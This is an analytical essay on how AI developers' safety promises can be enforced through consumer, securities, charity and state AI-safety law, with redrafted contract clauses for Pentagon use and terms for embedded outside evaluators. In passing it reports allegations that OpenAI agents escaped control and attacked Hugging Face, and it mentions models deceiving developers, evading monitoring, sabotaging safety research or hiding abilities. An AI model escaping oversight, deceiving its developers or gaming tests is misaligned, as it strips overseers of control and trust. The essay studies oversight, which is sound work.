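The FTC has enforced voluntary privacy promises for decades. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, promised customers that it wouldn't rent out their personal information without their consent. It rented the information, including the age ranges of customers' children, to marketers anyway. It then rewrote its policy to allow this and applied the new version to information it had collected under the old one. In 2004 the FTC charged that the original promise was deceptive and the retroactive change was unfair.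 Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

The case against Gateway was easy to make because the company did something specific that it had promised not to do. The sum was small because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek large fines if the company violates it. Facebook paid nothing in 2011 when it settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, but it paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order.

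Using this law to enforce a red line on military use would be harder. The FTC would have to show that the promise affected consumers' choices, which is plausible for someone who picked a chatbot because its maker refused to help with surveillance. It would also need evidence of how the Pentagon used the model. And a company can drop a promise for the future, as Google did with its weapons pledge in 2025, without deceiving anyone who signs up later. The FTC is also part of the same government as the Pentagon, so it is unlikely to act against a vendor for being too helpful to the military.

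The FTC may still act on other safety claims. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball mentions reports from the end of September that the agency was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

### Puffery

Courts call a company's vague praise of itself "puffery" and don't treat it as a false claim, because reasonable buyers wouldn't rely on it and nobody could prove it wrong. "The best coffee in town" is puffery, but "roasted this morning" is a factual claim.

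A suit that Florida filed against OpenAI in June 2026 challenges statements of both kinds. PPC Land quotes one in which OpenAI called safety "core to our mission". That is probably puffery, since a company could say it sincerely while making almost any product decision. In another, a LinkedIn advertisement, OpenAI assured parents that "always-on teen safety protections" were built into ChatGPT. A court can test that claim by checking whether the protections existed and whether they were ever off.

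Florida has other claims if the court dismisses some of OpenAI's statements as puffery. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, only four of the ten counts allege deceptive and unfair practices. Others, such as negligence and product liability, don't depend on what OpenAI advertised. Florida also seeks to hold Altman personally liable.

Much of the language in safety documents falls between these extremes. In its complaint, California says OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests took place under "strict control" and with "constant oversight". Whether control was "strict" is a matter of opinion, but the claim of "constant" oversight is easier to disprove. The state alleges that OpenAI for weeks missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also says that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.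 But this is the state's description of the assurances, and OpenAI's own wording may have been softer.

Consumer law and contract law treat hedges differently. In a contract, an exception on page 40 can override a promise on page 1. In a deception case, the court considers the overall impression on a reasonable reader, and fine print usually can't correct a misleading headline. So a company that announces "no mass surveillance" in large type and puts the exceptions in a linked document may be protected from a claim by its customer but not from one by an attorney general.

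### What state investigators can obtain

State attorneys general don't answer to the president, and they can demand documents that the public can't see. New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on June 12 on behalf of a coalition of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). After the Hugging Face attack, Alabama's Attorney General's Office (2026) announced its own subpoena of OpenAI over the company's safeguards. In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced another subpoena of OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*) and said his staff were also "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

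A subpoena doesn't guarantee answers. California complains that OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, though the state also says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California still has to prove these allegations.

The caption of its complaint cites the state's unfair competition law, which covers misleading statements, and its public nuisance law. The maximum penalty under the first is $2,500 per violation, but a court can count violations by the number of people a statement reached, so a widely read promise can lead to large penalties. The nuisance claim could lead to an order to fix the danger, regardless of what OpenAI had promised.

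Published documents can also be evidence in lawsuits that don't seek to enforce them. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide argue that ChatGPT was defective. Business Law Today explains that they rely on OpenAI's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, to show that it knew of the risks. OpenAI relies on the same documents to show that it tested the models and added safeguards. A promise that nobody could enforce on its own might still help a jury decide whether a company was careless.

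### Statements to investors

Investors have stronger remedies than consumers for some kinds of misleading statement. Under the main federal antifraud rule, investors must prove that a company misled them about something important, did so knowingly or recklessly, and caused them a loss. The SEC can sue without proving a loss. Buyers in a new share offering can recover for an important misstatement in the registration document without proving that the company knew it was false.

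OpenAI filed for a public listing in June 2026, so these rules may soon matter more for its safety claims. They already apply to Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, which have been public for years.

Companies try to limit their liability with risk factors, which warn investors about what could go wrong. A warning can be misleading if the harm has already happened. Facebook told investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data when, according to shareholders, it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed the shareholders to sue over this. An AI developer could have the same problem if it warns that a government customer "may" break its usage policy after one has.

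Hedged predictions are legally safer for a company because federal law protects many forward-looking statements from private suits if they come with meaningful warnings. With such warnings, a statement like "we intend to keep our safeguards" is hard to challenge. The statutory protection doesn't cover statements made in an initial public offering, although courts may still consider the warnings.

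Puffery is a defense here too. In 2019 another appeals court dismissed a suit that shareholders of the health insurer Cigna had based partly on general statements about integrity and compliance in the company's code of ethics. The court thought no reasonable investor would rely on those statements. A court would probably view a developer's statement that it is "committed to responsible AI" the same way.

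Even a successful suit would only compensate investors for a fall in the share price. It would do nothing for people the Pentagon tracked with the company's model. If the tracking made the company money and stayed secret, investors might have no loss to claim.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of high-compute models with annual revenue above $500 million to follow the frameworks they publish, and a developer can violate the law without misleading anyone. The attorney general can sue if a developer fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement about its risks or compliance, fails to report a serious incident, or breaks its own framework.

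The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company the framework duty covers, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. A California Assembly bill analysis shows that the maximum was $10 million before late amendments.

Those amendments also added an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exception applies only to the ban on misleading statements, so a developer that sincerely but wrongly believes it is following its framework could still owe a penalty for breaking it.

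That distinction matters for the best-known allegation under the Act. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in its framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused the company of releasing the model without safeguards the framework required at that level. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

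OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model with high cyber risk could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found no such ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for that kind of autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI hadn't followed it.

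OpenAI had explained its reading in the safety report it published with the model. If that explanation only clarified the requirement, the company may have complied all along. If it changed the substance of the requirement, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. That seems right as good practice, but the Act doesn't specify how a court should interpret an unclear framework.

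The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. California doesn't appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 by early December.

### Gaps in SB 53

The Act also fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, though it seems to have been written for such events. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, attributes this to the Act's narrow scope. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The closest category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but the deception must "materially" increase catastrophic risk. The duty to follow the framework isn't limited to such incidents, so an attorney general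 could still compare OpenAI's testing with the promises in its framework.

SB 53 is weaker still for defense contracts. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". The Act also doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. Suppose a developer's framework promises that a certain filter will always be on, but a Pentagon contract requires the developer to turn it off. The developer could argue that the contract overrides its duty under the Act to keep the promise.

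Detecting violations is another problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the Act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The Act's special protection for whistleblowers covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer outside the group who notices a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

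In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) presents the Act more favorably, as a way to gather evidence for later rules while companies keep some flexibility. Ziosi also concludes that California needs to strengthen its ability to assess models. According to Hirst and Hossain, Bonta's office has planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", which should help it judge whether a company's test did what its framework promised.

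### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as the other states that have enacted laws of this kind. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no developer can have broken it yet. The bill the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever the developer had promised. The final version dropped that ban.

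The EU's AI Act imposes its own duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Since August 2025, they have had to evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine these providers in August 2026.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet those duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to going ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable under criteria they define themselves. A company that breaks the code doesn't automatically break the Act, but it loses its simplest way to show compliance. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does. Like SB 53, the Act largely doesn't apply to the military, because it excludes AI systems used exclusively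 for military, defense or national security purposes.

### OpenAI's charitable mission

Attorneys general have one further way to hold OpenAI to its promises because it began as a charity. To restructure its business, the company needed to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025) quotes their warning that the safe deployment of AI was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they would enforce it.

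That October, Bonta said he had obtained concessions to ensure that OpenAI would prioritize safety and use its charitable assets properly (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarizing a Politico report, describes the result as a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. "Safety is core to our mission" may be puffery in an advertisement, but a charity's mission limits what it can do with its assets. That limit gave Bonta the leverage to turn a general aim into a specific duty. He would not have that leverage over a developer that was never a charity.

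### The incentive to promise less

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose two developers each release 20 models. One promises an outside test before every release and arranges 19. The other promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate" and arranges five. Under SB 53, the first developer could owe up to $1 million for the missed test, while the second probably owes nothing.

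The same incentive affects what counts as a breach. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called OpenAI's alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the current version and is honest about it. A careful lawyer would therefore make the plan easier to comply with.

There is little evidence that SB 53 has led companies to soften their promises. In February 2026, about eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic rewrote a firm promise as goals. Goals are legally safer now that the state can penalize a company for breaching its framework, but Anthropic gave competition as its reason. We can't separate the law's effect from everything else that changed that winter by looking at one rewrite. A better test would compare many companies' frameworks before and after January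 2026, but nobody seems to have published one.

Defenders of these laws can reply that minimum content rules stop companies from promising nothing, though the rules do more to prevent omissions than vague language. SB 53 lists ten subjects a framework must cover, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased models. A framework that left out outside assessment would violate the Act. But the developer chooses its own approach to each subject, and "we consider outside testing where appropriate" arguably describes an approach to outside assessment.

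California hasn't yet settled how much detail it will demand, and Ziosi treats this as one of the main choices in implementing the Act. Attorney General Bonta could sue over a framework so vague that it doesn't really describe an approach, but he can't write rules to update the Act's main definitions. Earlier drafts gave the attorney general that power, but the final version removed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

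Publicity may help hold a company to its promises. A developer has to publish and justify each material change to its framework, so it can't soften the framework quietly, and customers, employees and journalists can ask why it made the change. This is useful mainly when a company weakens an existing promise, and it doesn't help if the promise was vague from the start.

Duties that apply to every developer, whatever it has promised, address the incentive more directly. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risk is one example, though the word "acceptable" still leaves the developer a lot of room. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, after lobbying against the bill the year before. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) says this could also protect the company's lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. Both can be true, since a company that already does the outside tests loses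 little when the law requires them of everyone. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill in early December to slow AI development and manage its risks. If the bill's "speed limits" become law and apply regardless of what a developer's framework contains, the developer won't be able to avoid them by rewriting its promises.

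## Rewriting a weak commitment so that it can be enforced

A statute can bind every developer, but most limits on military AI are still in contracts and public pledges, which the parties write themselves. Better wording can make a signed promise much easier to enforce if the text also covers how anyone would discover a breach and what would happen next, though it won't make a reluctant party sign.

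Suppose a hospital hires a company to store patient records. The table lists nine parts that the hospital's lawyers would want in a promise of confidentiality.

| Part | Weak wording | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| A named duty-holder | "Records will be protected" | "The Company shall protect the Records" |
| "Shall" or "shall not" | "The Company should not disclose" | "The Company shall not disclose" |
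| Defined terms | "Sensitive information" | "'Records' means every file that identifies a patient" |
| A test of breach that doesn't depend on intent alone | "Shall not intentionally disclose" | "Shall not do anything that it knows, or should know, will disclose Records" |
| Records of what happened | "Will keep appropriate logs" | "Shall log each time anyone opens a file, and keep the log for five years" |
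| An inspector with access | "May invite a review" | "The Auditor may read the log at any time" |
| Notice and a deadline to cure | "The parties will discuss concerns" | "Shall correct a breach within ten days of written notice" |
| A remedy that arrives in time | The hospital can terminate after 90 days | The hospital can suspend the company's access the same day |
| A bar on silent amendment | "As updated from time to time" | "Only a signed and published amendment can change this" |

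The test of breach is the hardest part to write. If the hospital has to prove intent, the company can answer that a leak was careless. If every leak counts, the company is liable even for a theft it took every sensible precaution to prevent, and it will charge more to cover the risk. A "should know" standard is a compromise, though the two sides may argue about what a careful company would have known.

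A deadline to cure a breach works for an overdue report, but nobody can undo a leak, so the right to suspend access shouldn't have to wait for the deadline to pass.

### Altman's request as a surveillance clause

The three redrafts below are illustrations, not legal advice. Altman's sentence and Google's clause both cover surveillance and weapons, so to avoid repeating terms, the redraft of Altman's sentence covers only surveillance and the redraft of Google's clause covers only weapons. The middle column of each table can be read downward as continuous text.

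| Altman's memo | Redraft | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "We would ask for the contract to cover any use except" | "The Department shall not use the System, or let anyone else use it," | The customer now has a duty, and can't run searches for an excluded agency |
| "domestic surveillance" | "to search location, communications or browsing records about people in the United States, whether it collected or bought them," | A log can show a search, and officials can't define "surveillance" narrowly |
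| Illegal uses and those "unsuited to cloud deployments" | "unless a court order names those people or they consent." | The ban no longer depends on what else the law allows or where the model runs |
| No test of breach | "A search breaches this clause if the Department knew, or should have known, that the records included such people, whatever its purpose." | A foreign target is no longer an excuse |

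The court order has to name the people, because otherwise the Pentagon could argue that the special court's yearly approval of Section 702 collection covers every search of the data.

Both of the analyst's requests in the rally example would breach this clause, including the request to find visitors to a foreign consulate. The clause would still allow a wiretap on an American whom a judge has agreed to treat as a suspected spy. Its strictness also has drawbacks. If the Pentagon lawfully obtained the emails of the engineer in Istanbul, an analyst who used the model to search them might breach the clause because of the engineer's cousin in Ohio. The parties could exempt messages to and from foreign targets, but that would again allow some incidental searches of Americans' communications.

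The surveillance and weapons clauses both need terms for enforcement:

> The Department shall log every request and answer, and keep the log for five years. An Auditor whom both parties choose may read the log at any time. Within 24 hours of the Auditor's written notice of a likely breach, the Department shall stop that kind of use, and within ten days it shall correct the cause. If the Department does not, the Company may suspend service to the office responsible. A security-cleared arbitrator shall decide any dispute within 30 days. Only a signed amendment can change these terms, and the parties shall publish it.

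The redraft covers only OpenAI's system, so an analyst could still trace the phones with other software. It gives the people at the rallies no right to sue and doesn't require anyone to tell them about the search. The Pentagon would also have to agree to it, which seems unlikely. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic over a ban that was narrower in one respect, because it covered only "mass" surveillance.

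### Google's clause with a limit on approvals

| Google's reported terms | Redraft | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Is not intended for, and should not be used for" | "The Department shall not use the System to select a target for attack" | A duty replaces a statement of purpose and a recommendation |
| "Without appropriate human oversight and control" | "unless an operator approves that target after checking it against a second source from the past 48 hours. No operator shall approve more than ten targets an hour." | An auditor can check sources and times, but not whether oversight was "appropriate" |
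| Nothing on missile defense | "These limits do not apply to intercepting incoming missiles or drones." | A crew under attack may have only seconds |
| No right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making" | "This clause and its enforcement terms prevail over any other term." | Otherwise Google still couldn't object to a lawful use |

Ten approvals an hour allows six minutes for each target. The ten officers in the earlier hypothetical could then approve at most 800 targets in an eight-hour shift. The military would need 75 officers to approve 6,000 in the same shift. Both numbers in the clause are invented, and a real limit should come from tests of how quickly officers start to miss errors.

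Google's reported duty to help adjust its safety settings could stay, but the contract should forbid anyone to turn off the log.

No clause can make an officer look carefully. An officer could glance at the second source, approve the target and spend the remaining five minutes on something else. Two sources can also contain the same mistake if one copied the other.

### The Accord's auditor pledge as a duty

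Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the September accord's auditor pledge as a promise to "partner with" outside auditors or evaluators. That wording sounds more like a joint project than an inspection. Basu summarizes the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves".

The simplest way to make the pledge binding is to put it in a company's safety framework, because California can penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework. Here is a version for OpenAI.

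| The accord | Redraft | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that train and deploy frontier models | "OpenAI" | Nobody can dispute who has the duty |
| "Should" have an outside auditor or evaluator | "shall by December 31, 2026 appoint an Auditor that holds no shares in it," | Adds a duty, a date and a test of independence |
| The auditor assesses the company's controls | "and shall give the Auditor the same access as its own risk staff, to test each control in this framework twice a year." | An auditor can't test what it can't see |
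| Reports go to a board committee | "The Auditor may publish its findings without approval. OpenAI may remove only the kinds of information listed in the annex, within 14 days." | Outsiders learn the result, and soon |
| Fix the problems that auditors identify | "OpenAI shall fix each failure within 60 days or stop using the affected model." | Adds a deadline and a consequence |
| Nothing on amendment | "Changes to this section take effect 90 days after OpenAI publishes them." | Critics have time to object |

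The last sentence is weak because OpenAI writes its own framework and could amend the 90-day rule along with everything else in it. A contract with the auditor would solve this, because the auditor would have to agree to any change. The redraft also can't raise California's maximum penalty or make the attorney general sue.

### The six questions, before and after

| Question | Surveillance | Weapons | Auditor |
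|---|---|---|---|
| Which text governs? | From a staff memo to a signed contract | From a classified contract to one with a published clause | From a pledge to a safety framework that state law enforces |
| How strong is the verb? | From "would ask" to "shall not" | From "should not" to "shall not" | From "should" to "shall" |
| What conditions narrow it? | From illegality and the limits of the cloud to a court order or consent | From "appropriate" oversight to missile and drone defense | From whatever scope the company chooses to a list of permitted redactions |
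| Who interprets it? | From nobody to an arbitrator | From the Pentagon to an arbitrator | From the company to a court |
| Who can see a breach? | From nobody to an auditor with the logs | From the Pentagon to an auditor with the logs | From an auditor who reports to the board to one who can publish |
| What follows from one? | From nothing to suspension | From probably nothing to suspension | From bad publicity to a penalty |

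The answers for surveillance and weapons depend heavily on an auditor with access to classified logs, and no published agreement provides for one. The closest precedents are the agreements under which AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators into their own offices.

### Inspection terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's approval to publish, while METR is at the highest level.

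OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms let OpenAI ask for redactions and delays in publication. Transluce describes its terms in useful detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, as does Apollo in statements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

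| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff have, without customer data, privileged legal advice or, usually, model architecture | A handful of models and selected tests for six weeks. OpenAI decides on requests for more | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for a team of six over four months |
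| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report, but can't publish results on internal-only models | Two reports. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can prove it independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what fits them | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and "other non-public information" | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable" |
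| What the evaluator can disclose about limits | The access it received, and whether it thinks redactions were justified | Which requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions affected the conclusions, and any attestation OpenAI declined |

Each agreement has a term the others could use. Anthropic's access is the broadest. Apollo's rule against redacting a finding merely because it is unfavorable would improve the other two. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody besides OpenAI's executives will see what the public can't. The verb "request" might mean that Transluce can refuse a redaction, but Transluce lists redaction among its "important restrictions".

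These agreements also show why "access" needs a definition. In September, Altman pledged employee-level access for embedded evaluators. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly kept its promise under the White House accord but not Altman's pledge. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that the limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's safeguards work. Listing the systems and records that evaluators can open would have prevented the argument about what OpenAI had promised.

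The list has to include more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

### Redaction in practice

Early experience suggests that the breadth of a company's redaction right is a poor guide to how much it will remove. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's August report for METR under the older terms. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but removed nothing.

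METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out two weeks later and measures how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. That is plausible for this subject, and an evaluator with more access will collect more secrets. But readers now have to trust METR's judgment on points they might otherwise have checked themselves.

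Anthropic used a right that covered "any non-public information", which is much broader than the set categories it had announced on October 15. The assessment may have been under a separate agreement, but the difference is still a good reason to put the categories in the contract itself.

METR's best protection was its right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Any inspection clause could include the same right, because it lets readers see how much they are taking on trust without revealing what was redacted.

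Redactions can change a reader's conclusions. 春夏冬 reports that after seeing the unredacted August report, METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested. They recommended that the company publish four of the redacted items.

Independence is harder to write into a contract than access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because Anthropic can revoke its authority and, as METR itself discloses, some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The terms, published after the essay, don't seem to remove either problem. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiner. Anthropic appears to recognize at least part of the difficulty. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI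 Tools* (2026) reports that the company plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

### Inspectors on classified networks

A usage limit restricts how the Pentagon uses the model, so an inspector checking compliance needs the Pentagon's logs, a security clearance and permission to report to someone outside the department. Anthropic can let METR inspect Anthropic's offices, but it can't give METR access to a Pentagon network.

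The Pentagon's inspector general already has the clearances and a legal right to the department's records, but the office's independence is limited. The secretary of defense can stop an audit that involves operational plans or intelligence, although the inspector general must then tell Congress. The president can also remove the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025.

Both parties would choose a private auditor with a security clearance, and the contract would set the auditor's duties. The auditor could send a full report to the Pentagon, the vendor's cleared lawyers and the congressional committees that oversee the military. The public could get a few unclassified sentences, such as "The Auditor reviewed 3,000 requests, found two breaches and received all the logs it asked for." If the Pentagon had withheld logs, the auditor would have to disclose that too. This requirement adapts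 METR's best protection to secret work.

Cleared reviewers have found this kind of abuse before. Justice Department lawyers who review FBI searches of Section 702 data found that agents had looked up people arrested during the 2020 protests. The public learned of it only in 2023, so a contract should also set a date for the unclassified summary.

Reading a random sample of requests works well only for common breaches. If one request in a thousand breaks the rules, an auditor who reads 500 at random has about a 39 percent chance of seeing a breach, and would have to read about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance. The auditor would almost certainly miss a single rally search among a million requests. The auditor therefore needs to search the whole log for signs of a breach, such as requests that combine phone records with American addresses.

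The logs may also be incomplete. In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) question whether the Pentagon itself can get the data it needs to monitor systems that use vendor-owned technology. They also report that the Pentagon has sharply cut back on testing major weapons. An inspection clause should therefore cover the records of the Pentagon, the vendor, and any integrator between them.

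### What stricter wording costs

People can evade a precise rule by slightly changing the activity or how they describe it. The Pentagon might describe the model as "ranking" targets rather than selecting them, or replace phone records with images from license-plate cameras. The drafter can pair the precise rule with a broader standard, for example by adding "or any other record that shows where a person has been" to a rule about phone records. But someone then has to interpret the standard, and an honest analyst can't always predict what they will decide.

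It is also too early to be precise about some risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A company's training may have only taught a model to do well on the tests, so a framework that required a certain score could reward the wrong thing. The auditor redraft is precise about access and dates but lets the auditor choose the tests, which makes results harder to compare between companies. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has also raised this problem, according to EconoTimes.

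The Pentagon's main worry is that a vendor's limits will interfere with an operation. The redrafts rely on logs and suspension, so they give the model no new reason to refuse a request during a battle, but they also let the first forbidden search succeed. Suspension could still endanger troops, so the parties might let a commander continue for 72 hours after certifying in writing that stopping would lead to deaths. Some commanders would probably overuse this exception, which is a reason to require the auditor to publish the number of certificates.

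Strict terms may also send the Pentagon to a vendor with less strict ones. A vendor could respond by narrowing the ban and keeping the enforcement terms, since a department that has no plans to track protesters gives up little by agreeing not to, but a narrower ban leaves many other uses unrestricted. Vendors could jointly insist on identical terms, but they might then face antitrust claims.

Governments could themselves end competition over terms by requiring the same terms of every supplier. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) suggests making compliance with the law of war a condition of entry and awarding extra points for features such as auditability. If several large buyers did this, manufacturers would have a reason to build to the same standard everywhere. The proposal works for logs and testing, which buyers can demand from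 manufacturers. It works much less well for limits on the buyer, because a government that wants fewer restrictions on itself won't require suppliers to impose them.

Finally, companies may stop making enforceable promises. The drafter can make these promises less risky for companies by separating a short list of duties from a longer list of items labeled as goals, and by setting a lower penalty for breaches that the company reports itself. Companies will then be tempted to move anything difficult to the list of goals. They might also report small breaches and hide serious ones, so the lower penalty should apply only after the auditor confirms that the report is complete.
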